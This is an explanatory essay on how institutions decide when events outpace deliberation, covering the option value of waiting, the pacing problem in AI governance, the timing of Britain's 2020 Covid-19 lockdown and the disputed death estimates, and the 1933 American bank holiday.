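# How institutions decide when events move faster than they can deliberate

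## How decisions come to arrive faster than institutions can make them

Legislatures, courts, regulators and company boards decide by procedure. Someone gathers evidence, the people a decision would affect get a chance to object, and a group with authority votes or rules. The procedure is slow on purpose, so that mistakes can be found before they bind anyone. Most decisions can wait. A planning inquiry can overrun by three months, for example, without the site changing in the meantime.

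Some decisions cannot wait for a committee to meet, because infections spread, depositors empty their accounts and missiles fly in the meantime. Governments have long handled such cases with an *emergency power*, legal authority to act without the usual procedure for a limited time or purpose. The rapid development of artificial intelligence (AI) has raised a broader worry that ordinary lawmaking and oversight may be too slow for much of what they have to govern.

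Two quantities describe the difficulty. The *decision window* is the time between learning that one has to choose and the moment the choice stops making a difference. The *deliberation time* is the time an institution's own procedure needs to gather evidence, hear objections and decide. A late warning shortens the window just as a fast event does. The window for responding to a missile closes at a definite moment, but in an epidemic it narrows day by day, and a measure that would have stopped the disease if taken early only slows it a few weeks later.

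### Short windows and long queues

In the simplest case, an institution has less time to make a single decision than its procedure requires. If a regulator must give thirty days' notice before a hearing and the harm will be complete in ten, the hearing will come too late however diligent the staff are. The regulator can act in time only if the procedure changes or the event slows down.

An institution can also fall behind when each matter's window leaves enough time to decide it. Suppose an agency receives 12 matters a week and can clear 10. After 13 weeks it has a backlog of 26, and a new file waits 2.6 weeks before anyone opens it. Each file still takes as long to handle once opened, so officials who look only at how they handle a case will find nothing wrong. But if these matters have a window of two weeks, the agency has been reaching new files too late since about the tenth week, when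 the backlog passed 20. Extra staff reduce the backlog slowly. If the agency raises its rate to 14 a week at the end of the thirteenth week, it needs another 13 weeks to clear the queue. It can take the urgent files first, but the others may then wait indefinitely.

### What delay costs, and what haste costs

When a quantity doubles at regular intervals, we can calculate exactly how much it grows during a delay. If T is the *doubling time*, the time it takes to double, then the quantity doubles d/T times during a delay d, which multiplies it by 2^(d/T). If infections double every 3.5 days, a 7-day delay means two doublings and four times as many infections. If they double every 14 days, the same delay multiplies them by only about 1.4.

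An institution that misjudges how fast a problem is growing therefore also misjudges how long it can deliberate. Officials who believe the doubling time is seven days, when it is really three and a half, expect a week of discussion to double the problem, but it quadruples. The formula holds only while growth stays steady, and growth slows as epidemics run out of people to infect and bank runs use up deposits. It gives the size of the problem when the institution acts, not the eventual harm.

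Speed is not a virtue in itself. Officials who act on a danger that does not exist raise a *false alarm*, those who fail to act on a real one leave a *missed alarm*, and a hurried choice that nobody can undo may be the worse error. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs will, in important cases, justify restricting an activity that looks worthwhile on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice over two periods. An owner can develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is permanent, and the owner learns its later benefits only at the start of the second period.

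Some invented numbers show the effect. Building now brings 10 in the first period and then, with equal chances, either a gain of 100 or a loss of 60 in the second. Leaving the land alone brings nothing. The second period is worth 20 on average, so building now is worth 30. An analyst who works only with averages values building one period later at 20, and so recommends building now. But an owner who waits will know by then which outcome holds, and will build only if it is the gain. Waiting is therefore worth half of 100, or 50, which is 20 more than building now.

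In general, the value of waiting for information is the expected value of choosing the better option after the information arrives, minus the higher of the two options' expected values without it. In the example, that is 50 minus 20, or 30. Fisher proves that this difference is never negative, without assuming that anyone dislikes risk.

Fisher explains that waiting has value only if the owner learns something from it and is still free to choose afterwards. The original model also assumes what Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call independent learning, where information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. Waiting teaches people nothing if they can discover the effects of something only by trying it.

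Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of climate change, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions but may also be unable to reverse the warming that builds up while they study the matter. In the land example, building at once would be the right choice if waiting cost more than 20. When a danger doubles every few days, the harm from waiting rises steeply, so a good reason to wait on Monday may no longer hold by Friday.

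### Four ways of coping

An institution can debate its response in advance and set a *trigger*, a measurable condition that starts an action without a new decision. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. But someone has to guess beforehand which number will indicate danger, and a poor guess leads to false alarms or missed dangers.

*Delegation* gives the power to act to a smaller group, an official or a machine. One judge can rule sooner than nine, and a computer can decide sooner than either. When a machine acts, a *human in the loop* must approve each action, while a *human on the loop* watches and can stop the machine. The second arrangement is much faster, but it depends on the watcher noticing a problem in time.

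An institution can instead gain time with a *holding measure*, a temporary step that freezes a situation so that a decision can come later. A familiar example is a court order that stops a demolition until the hearing. Freezes tend to last, so legislators often attach a *sunset clause*, a rule that ends a power or measure on a set date unless somebody renews it.

The remaining option is to speed up deliberation itself, through shorter notice periods, more staff, or software that helps people digest evidence and find agreement. This leaves the decision with the people who normally make it, though in practice the hearing of objections is easy to cut.

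Some of these remedies suit only one kind of lateness. A holding measure lengthens a short window, but it does not help the agency that receives 12 files for every 10 it completes, because each freeze requires another decision later. Triggers and delegation relieve a queue by taking cases out of it.

### Why the question has become pressing

Lawyers worried about the speed of technology well before the present generation of AI. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects their arguments about the *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than the law and ethics that should guide it. Marchant argues in his own chapter that computing power and DNA sequencing improved exponentially over the same decades in which American legislatures, agencies and courts became slower to react. The United States Congress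 caused some of the problem itself when it tied the duties of areas with polluted air to a particular ozone standard. It made no allowance for a change in the standard, although the same statute requires the environmental regulator to revise it periodically. Marchant's remedies include faster rule-making, mandatory periodic reviews, sunset clauses, and rules that state principles and leave out technical detail.

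In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 federal documents on AI and found that several enacted measures took more than a year to get from proposal to law, the slowest 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 fewer than 100 days after GPT-5. But the 664-day measure set up a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service, with AI as one possible topic, and another, which took 445 days, provided AI training for government purchasing staff. There was little reason to hurry either, so the figures show how long Congress takes over routine matters, not how long it needs in an emergency. Hung and colleagues also point out that general laws that never mention AI may already cover some of the risks.

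The subject of a law can change while legislators are still drafting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, observes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It gives the example of rules that apply to an AI model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer over each answer. That computation does not count towards the training total, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

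Legislators can spend years on a law and still pass it before the evidence they need is available. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, one participant remarked that the European Union's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the trap in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, industries and habits have grown up around the technology. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting early may entrench measures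 that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The case for waiting in the land model assumes that the owner keeps full freedom to choose until the information comes. In Collingridge's dilemma that freedom shrinks during the wait, so the second of Fisher's two conditions gradually fails. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply: many small units over a few very large ones, low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown, and several options open at once. Genus and Stirling find this advice more useful than the dilemma, which other writers cite far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. They also note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to share in controlling it, but never explained how to identify them beforehand or how they would prevail against powerful interests.

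### A century in a decade, and the reply

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse make the boldest claim about how much worse the mismatch could become. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed history, physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the moon by the middle of 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and thirty former colonies write their constitutions within a single year.

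MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster change matters because people and many institutional schedules do not speed up with it. If they did, the same people would make the same choices, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a rigid schedule, they cite the American drug regulator, the FDA, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. This rule may help to explain why, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. In a world that moved ten times faster, 150 days' worth of events would happen during the 15-day notice period.

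MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the thinking work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the work humans can do. Once AI contributes about as much research as humans, they argue, total research effort will grow at roughly the AI rate, and a century's worth of new technology in under ten years becomes likely. They acknowledge that progress would be slower where it depends on expensive or lengthy experiments, as in drug development. They also expect AI advisers to help with decisions, though human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people could decide.

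Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much of this but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they hold that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For example, AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but patients benefit only after clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need for safety. They also ask whether drug testing can become faster, and argue that institutions need serious reform. In their view, slowing change can gain valuable time but does harm once preserving existing arrangements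 becomes an end in itself.

They also doubt the premise that AI will soon stand in for researchers. In their first tests, leading AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own) did open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such work and easily verified tasks, on which AI has advanced very fast. These are early results, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

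Both camps believe that people and organisations are slow, but they disagree about the effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse think slowness leaves decision-makers behind events. Kapoor and colleagues think it also slows the events, because a technology has to pass through the same organisations before it changes much. Each is probably right about different things. A new drug needs trials, doctors and somebody to pay for it, so the institutions that must decide about it will usually have years. But exploiting a newly discovered flaw in widely used software takes only one capable attacker, and an AI company can decide on its own to train a more powerful model. Slow adoption in hospitals and offices does not give institutions more time to decide about either.

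## Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown, January to March 2020

On 23 March 2020 the British government ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19, nearly nine weeks after its scientific advisers first met about the virus on 22 January. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, heard 166 witnesses, reconstructed those weeks in detail and reported in November 2025. Hallett judged the response "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Her verdict covers the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which are responsible for health in their own territories.

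Ministers had two chances to act. While infections were still few, milder measures might have prevented the need for a lockdown. After that chance had passed, a lockdown could still limit deaths, but by less with each day of delay. Hallett found that a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time anyone in government considered one.

### January and February

Scientists started early, and Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, writes that his team at Imperial College London began work on 13 January. Five people produced its first estimate of the size of the outbreak in Wuhan, and by mid-March about 80 staff and students were contributing. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, called the first meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on 22 January as a precaution. SAGE brings together experts from government, universities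 and industry and gives ministers a single consensus view. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, notes that governments had typically used it for short emergencies, whereas for Covid-19 it met 105 times in two years.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Britain had little testing capacity and no adequate surveillance system, so decision-makers did not realise how far the virus was spreading undetected. A country that tests few people finds few cases, even if many people are infected.

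The health department made this worse with misleading assurances, and many people in government believed that Britain was well prepared for a pandemic. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, published by the barristers who represented bereaved families, highlights the finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Downing Street and the Cabinet Office that the department was managing the crisis effectively. This later proved unjustified, but colleagues who believed it had little reason to press for action. The devolved governments relied too heavily on London to lead, so a misjudgement there affected them too.

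Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 a "lost month" in her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. Scientists had put forward a worst case in which up to 80 per cent of the population caught the virus, so a shortage of alarming forecasts cannot explain the lost month. But ministers still had to judge how likely the worst case was, and the case counts that might have settled the question were unreliable.

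SAGE also worked without a clear statement of the government's aim. Spreading infections out so that hospitals can cope requires different measures from driving infections down as far as possible, and scientists cannot say which measures are better until someone chooses the aim. SAGE does not make policy, so it could not make that choice for ministers. The government's initial approach was to slow the spread.

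The modellers did not deal with ministers directly either. Ferguson says he had no meeting or discussion with any minister during the pandemic. He believed that scientists should explain the consequences of different choices without campaigning for one of them, because they have no more democratic right to decide than other citizens and because advisers who lobby in public may lose the government's trust. He also acknowledges the opposing view that scientists may feel obliged to speak out when time is short. On 10 March he emailed Ben Warner, a Downing Street adviser, a paper on the timing and triggering of restrictions. According to counsel's summary in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), he was extremely keen for the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, to see and understand it.

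### From 13 to 23 March

England recorded its first Covid-19 death on 5 March. A week later the government asked people with a persistent dry cough or a fever to isolate themselves. On Friday 13 March, SAGE concluded that there were more cases than it had thought. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) attributes the underestimate to a lag of five to seven days in the data that reached the modellers.

By the delay formula from the previous section, if infections double every three and a half days, figures that are five days old understate the current number by a factor of about 2.7, and figures that are seven days old by a factor of four. This fits the Inquiry's finding that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates, and that merely slowing the virus could still leave hospitals overwhelmed. SAGE drew a milder conclusion at the time, that Britain might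 be further along the curve but still on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak".

The minutes also show the pace of SAGE's deliberation. SAGE advised that households with a case should isolate, and that elderly and vulnerable people should keep their distance from others, "soon", as long as this could be done well and fairly. The modelling sub-group was to consider further restrictions on Monday 16 March, and SAGE was to return to them on Tuesday 17 March. That is very quick for a scientific committee, but at a doubling time of three and a half days, infections would more than double between the Friday and the Tuesday.

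On Monday 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they had symptoms, asked their households to quarantine with them, and told everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. All of this was advice, and ministers did not make staying at home compulsory until 23 March. They could not have had much evidence by then of whether the advice was working. People take days to fall ill after they catch the virus and longer to need a hospital bed, and the figures then took most of another week to reach the modellers.

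Fisher's condition for waiting, that the decision-maker must learn something useful in the meantime, was therefore only weakly met. The harm from waiting was also growing every day.

SAGE had reported to COBR, the government's emergency committee, but in mid-March the government set up new groups of ministers to run the response. Vallance told the Inquiry that scientific advice still went straight into regular Downing Street meetings, but that between March and May it was less clear how it reached the new groups. In May the government replaced these groups with two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, supported by a taskforce. Vallance thought this arrangement was more sensible and said that ministers began asking the scientists better questions.

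Hallett found that Johnson's government frequently sidelined the full Cabinet in big decisions over the course of the pandemic, and that the centre of government had a "toxic and chaotic" culture. Delegating to a small group usually means somewhat less scrutiny but faster decisions. In early 2020 Britain seems to have lost scrutiny without deciding any faster. Ministers did not look hard enough at what a lockdown would do to children's education, to vulnerable people or to the economy, and when it began none of the four governments had a plan for ending it.

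Hallett nevertheless rejects the criticism that the four governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March. By then they had clear and compelling advice that without a lockdown the loss of life would be unacceptable. She criticises them for having left themselves no other choice. If the advisory measures had come earlier, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

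### What a week was worth

The best-known estimate in the Inquiry's report is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. It comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). Ferguson co-wrote the paper and gave the Inquiry evidence based on it.

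Knock and colleagues divided the population of each of England's seven health service regions by age and stage of infection. In their model, people start out susceptible, become infected, then infectious, and then recover, go to hospital or die. The model tracks care home residents and workers separately. The researchers then searched for the parameter values, such as the transmission rate at different times, that best reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys. They used data on 17,702 hospital patients to work out how long people spent at each stage of treatment.

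At the outset, each infected person passed the virus on to an estimated 2.8 others on average. In the middle of the first lockdown that number, the effective reproduction number or R, was 0.68. An epidemic grows when R is above one and shrinks when it is below.

The researchers reran the fitted model with different lockdown dates. With the actual lockdown date, the model gives 48,600 deaths by 1 July. Locking down a week earlier gives an estimate of 25,600 deaths (range 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down a week later gives 132,800 (range 91,900 to 180,700). Even if every assumption in the model is right, the earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere between roughly 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

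The simple delay formula suggests a larger reduction in deaths. With infections doubling every three and a half days, a lockdown seven days sooner would have begun when the epidemic was a quarter of the size. If deaths had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 36,000 fewer. The model's results also do not fit a single doubling time. In the model, locking down a week earlier divides deaths by 1.9, which the formula gives for a doubling time of about 7.6 days. Locking down a week later multiplies them by 2.7, which implies a doubling time of about 4.8 days.

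Some deaths evidently depend much less on the date than others. As a rough check, suppose that a fixed number of deaths, A, would have happened whichever of the three dates the government chose, and that the rest, B, grow by a factor g with each week of delay. Deaths after a delay of w weeks are then

D(w) = A + B × g^w

where w is −1 for the earlier lockdown, 0 for the actual one and 1 for the later one. The model's three central estimates give A of about 17,000, B of about 31,600 and g of about 3.7. For the deaths that respond to timing, that is a doubling time of 3.7 days, close to what the formula assumed. Three unknowns will always fit three numbers, so the calculation proves nothing by itself, and no real block of deaths is wholly fixed. It does show that the formula can be right about infections and still overstate the lives saved.

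Care homes are the most likely source of the deaths that were hardest to prevent. Knock and colleagues attribute 28 per cent of Covid-19 deaths up to 1 August to them. Infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown had reduced them elsewhere, because staff and residents cannot avoid close contact. In the model, halving residents' contact with the general population did not markedly change the number of deaths in care homes.

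Delay also harmed some regions more than others. The epidemic in London and the South East began about two weeks ahead of the rest of the country, so the single national lockdown date fell at different stages of each region's epidemic. A further week's delay would have raised deaths by an estimated 117 per cent in London and 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire, where the virus was less established and had more room to grow, though these regional estimates are very uncertain.

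When the lockdown ended mattered much less than when it began. Keeping the restrictions for two more weeks might have prevented 8,300 deaths by 2 December, about a third of the number the model gives for locking down a week earlier. Knock and colleagues caution that an earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity and could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* likewise notes that the Inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have lowered the death toll of the whole pandemic.

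### The dispute over 23,000

In its executive summary, the Inquiry wrote that modelling "has established" the reduction of 48 per cent. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, objected. In a letter of 19 February, its head argued that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the confidence anyone could have in the figure (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). A model's assumptions add uncertainty beyond the range around its central estimate.

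Humpherson also objected to how the Inquiry described the 23,000 figure. The Inquiry presented it as the effect of bringing the compulsory lockdown forward by a week, to 16 March. But Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the modelled scenario also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so people start to keep their distance on about 9 March. The paper did not state this explicitly.

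The distinction matters if the voluntary measures had any effect. Moving the whole sequence earlier removes a week in which the virus was spreading almost unchecked, whereas replacing the advice of 16 March with a compulsory lockdown that day would have removed a week in which people were already cutting their contacts, so it would probably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives. The published figures do not include an estimate of how many fewer.

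In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded that "established" was too definitive and noted that the body of the report uses "estimated" and "could have". The Inquiry has since tightened its checks on the statistics in its summaries. Connah conceded less about the scenario, replying that the clarification "does not change the position". By his account, the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier rests on all of the written and oral evidence, and the model only illustrates it. This reasonably defends the finding on timing, but it does not justify using the number to measure what a compulsory lockdown alone would have achieved.

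In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), Simon Wood of the University of Edinburgh and Ernst Wit of the Università della Svizzera italiana challenge Knock and colleagues' central claim, that only full lockdowns pushed R below one. Wood and Wit point out that even the simplest version of the model behind this claim has 684 compartments for each region, and that every added detail brings assumptions that are harder to check. The model also lets the trend in transmission change direction only on the dates of important policy changes. Wood and Wit rebuilt it with a smooth curve instead and concluded that R was probably below one, and infections already falling, some days before the lockdown began.

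Nobody counted infections directly in March 2020, so both teams had to work backwards from deaths and hospital records. The interval between infection and death varies by weeks from one patient to the next, which makes it very difficult to tell a peak on 19 March from one on 24 March. The estimated date depends heavily on how each team's model allows transmission to change.

If Wood and Wit are right, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution made infections start to fall. That would weaken the case for a compulsory order but not the case for acting sooner, because the voluntary measures could also have come earlier. Hallett's remark that earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary is compatible with this reading. How much the legal order added to the advice remains in dispute, and the figure of 23,000 cannot settle it because the scenario behind that figure moved both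 earlier.

Wood has also questioned the cost of the response. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) start from the forecast of half a million British deaths with minimal precautions. Subtracting the recorded deaths leaves at most about 300,000 lives saved, or 3 million years of life at ten years per person. They estimate extra borrowing and lost output at a trillion pounds, or more than £300,000 per year of life saved. Britain's medicines assessor usually approves treatments costing up to £30,000 per year of life.

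The comparison attributes all of the economic damage to the restrictions. Wood and colleagues accept that some of it would have happened under any response, since frightened people stay away from shops and offices without an order. The comparison also assesses the response as a whole, so it gives little information about timing. If milder measures work, a government that acts early can avoid or shorten a lockdown, saving money as well as lives. The risk is that it acts against an outbreak that would have stayed small.

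### The four nations in the autumn

By September 2020 ministers had tests, a working advisory system and the experience of the spring, so missing data was no longer much of an excuse. The UK's four governments faced the same virus but made decisions in different ways.

England introduced a limit of six people at social gatherings on 14 September and local tiers of restrictions on 14 October. Knock and colleagues estimate that these slowed transmission in most regions without bringing R below one. The Inquiry holds that a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown with an end date fixed in advance, in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the second national lockdown. The government had warnings that its measures were too weak but did not impose a circuit breaker. Johnson announced the second lockdown on 31 October, and it ran from 5 November to 1 December. The Inquiry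 also blames Johnson's changes of mind.

Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" didn't begin until 23 October, 18 days later. Yet the Welsh Cabinet was fully engaged and mostly decided by consensus, as the Inquiry favours. In Northern Ireland, ministers from rival parties held divided and chaotic meetings, and agreed to four weeks of restrictions from 16 October, although their advisers wanted six. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly. Cases grew more gradually there, and the country avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

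The comparison suggests that concentrating power in a small group allows a government to decide quickly but does not ensure that it will. A few ministers held authority in Scotland, but the same was often true in England, where the government was late. The more consultative Welsh government was late as well. The evidence is limited to four cases whose epidemics differed in size and timing, so some of Scotland's success may have had other causes. When the more transmissible Alpha variant spread at the end of 2020, all four governments failed to act until infections had reached critical levels, although the Inquiry calls the threat entirely foreseeable.

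### Delaying the reopening in 2021

The Delta variant emerged in March 2021, while the four governments were easing their third round of restrictions in stages. They postponed planned relaxations so that more people could be vaccinated first. The Inquiry counts this as a lesson learned, and it is an example of a holding measure that worked.

Putting off a decision about restrictions let the virus spread in March 2020, when they were not yet in force, but kept it in check in 2021, when they were. Each week of delay in 2021 also meant that more people were vaccinated, a benefit that did not depend on letting infections rise. The governments knew roughly how long they needed, because they could count the doses. None of this was true of the week between the advice and the order in 2020, when delay brought little information and no protection.

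Later in 2021 the governments took a greater risk. The Omicron variant, which arrived that winter, was milder than its predecessors but far more transmissible. The Inquiry counts over 30,000 British deaths with Covid-19 from November 2021 to the following June. Hallett warns that the outcome would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or Omicron as severe as earlier variants.

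### Rebuilding the machinery

Hallett made 19 recommendations, and several are meant to settle in advance who will decide. She recommended that COBR handle the start of a pandemic. If the emergency lasts, a strategy group should take the major decisions, such as entering and leaving lockdown, and an operational group should carry them out, with explicit provision for involving the Cabinet. A central taskforce in each nation should commission advice and keep a single picture of the data. Each government should also arrange formal cover for a leader who cannot work.

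In *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, published on 25 March, the UK Government (2026) broadly agreed. Ministers accepted the recommendation on cover for the Prime Minister and pointed to the Amber Book, the government's crisis manual, which since April 2025 has recommended two Cabinet committees of the kind Hallett describes. Officials have drafted plans for a pandemic taskforce and tested parts of it in Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal held in September and October 2025. But the two committees are only a default, and the Prime Minister of the day will choose the actual structure. The response also contains no commitment to bring a decision such as a lockdown to the full Cabinet.

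These arrangements might have prevented the muddle of mid-March 2020, when it became unclear how scientists' advice reached ministers. They would have helped less in February, when COBR and SAGE already existed but the government lacked good data and a reason to doubt its own assurances. Hallett's proposals for committees and taskforces do not include a trigger, such as a level of hospital admissions at which ministers must meet and decide.

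Deciding quickly also leaves out the people whom a decision will affect. In its report, the Inquiry concedes that many decision-makers may have felt they had no time to formally assess how their measures would affect particular groups. Hallett asked for a legal duty to assess the effect on children's rights, but the government declined, saying that compulsory assessments could become mechanical. She accepted that officials may have to pause equality assessments in a national crisis, as long as they resume them as soon as possible. Outside scientists also had little chance to object in spring 2020, because the government did not begin publishing SAGE's advice until 29 May.

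Ministers can make emergency regulations in two main ways. Under the *draft affirmative procedure*, they lay a draft before Parliament, which must approve it before it becomes law. Under the *made affirmative procedure*, they make the law at once and Parliament votes afterwards on whether it may continue. The second is much faster, but it lets mistakes take effect before anyone outside government has looked for them. The Inquiry found that people confused official advice with binding rules during the pandemic, which damaged trust and in some cases left the police practically unable to enforce the restrictions.

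Hallett wants the draft procedure to be standard for wide-ranging emergency powers under public health law, with clear criteria for any exception. Regulations that ministers make before their legislature approves them should carry a sunset clause, typically of two months, and ministers should report to the legislature every two months on their use of the powers. She also asked for a review of whether the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general law on emergencies, could serve as a stopgap until Parliament passes a law designed for the crisis. The government agreed and plans to include the review in a report due by March 2027.

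Ministers were more guarded about the draft procedure. They said sunset clauses and reporting duties were useful and had worked in earlier laws. But they said that each emergency needs its own approach and that the government of the day should choose the procedure. A future government would then choose in the first days of an emergency, when the quicker route is most attractive and Parliament has the least time to argue for the slower one.

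## Bank runs: the 1933 bank holiday and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

British ministers had weeks to decide on a lockdown, but officials facing a bank run may have only a weekend. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and invests most of the money in loans and bonds that take years to repay. It keeps a little cash, enough for an ordinary day. If many customers want their money at once, the bank has to sell assets quickly, usually for less than it could get by waiting.

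A hypothetical example shows why a run feeds on itself. A bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 10 in cash and bonds that will eventually pay 95 but would sell for only 80 per cent of that today. If depositors withdraw 30, the bank pays out its cash and raises the other 20 by selling bonds that would have paid 25. Its remaining bonds will pay 70, which is exactly what it owes the remaining depositors. Any withdrawal beyond 30 leaves too little for those who stay, and if everyone withdraws, the last 14 of the 100 go unpaid.

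A depositor who expects the others to withdraw less than 30 can therefore safely leave the money in the bank, while one who expects more should withdraw immediately. Either belief comes true if enough depositors hold it, so a bank that owns 105 and owes 100 can still fail in an afternoon.

The authorities have to act before the bank has sold too many of its assets, and before customers of similar banks decide that their own deposits are at risk. Unlike an epidemic, a bank run can speed up because officials are meeting about it. Depositors who hear that officials are discussing their bank may well withdraw their money that evening.

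### Michigan closes its banks

Thousands of American banks failed in the three years before 1933. On 14 February 1933, the governor of Michigan, William Comstock, closed every bank in the state to save one of them, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit. The carmaker Henry Ford, its largest depositor, and the Treasury had failed to agree on a rescue. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, traces the national panic to this order, which confirmed people's fear that the banks were unsafe.

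Comstock had taken a holding measure without planning what would follow. Depositors elsewhere learned that a governor might shut their bank overnight, which gave them good reason to withdraw their money first. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied they would copy Michigan. Indiana instead let its banks limit withdrawals to as little as a tenth of one per cent, and so never had to declare a closure. Maryland's governor gave in and declared a bank holiday on 24 February. Currency held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March, and by 4 March every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals.

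### Waiting for a president

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, works through twelve regional Reserve Banks. By law, each had to hold gold worth at least 40 per cent of the paper money it issued. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, George Harrison, who ran the New York Reserve Bank, reported on 1 March that its gold had fallen below that minimum. Officials in Washington offered to suspend the requirement. Harrison replied that this would not stop people from demanding gold, and that closing banks nationwide would "allow time for the enactment of remedial legislation".

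Only the president could order a national bank holiday, and Franklin Roosevelt, who had won the election in November, would not take office until 4 March. According to Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism*, the outgoing president, Herbert Hoover, was generally unwilling to act without Roosevelt's public support and doubted that the 1917 wartime law his officials proposed to use would survive in court. Roosevelt would promise only not to oppose him. Treasury and Federal Reserve staff had already drafted the order, but it was held up because no one was willing to sign it.

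The officials turned to the states. New York's leading bankers had told their governor that they "would rather stay open and take their beating", but they changed their minds on 3 March. Early on inauguration day, the Treasury group persuaded the governors of New York and Illinois to close their banks. At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, about 36 hours after taking the oath, Roosevelt suspended all banking transactions nationwide for four days. His proclamation drew on drafts written for Hoover.

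### From closure to reopening

When the banks closed, neither the incoming nor the outgoing officials knew what they would do next. They conferred for four days and nights and finished a bill on Wednesday afternoon. Congress received the Emergency Banking Act on Thursday 9 March, and within nine hours the House had passed it without a recorded vote, the Senate had passed it by 73 to 7, and Roosevelt had signed it.

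The Emergency Banking Act approved the closure after the fact and let the government choose which banks could reopen. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, could strengthen weak banks by buying their shares. The Reserve Banks could issue emergency money backed by a bank's loans and bonds instead of gold. Congress left almost every decision about the reopening to officials, including what counted as a sound bank.

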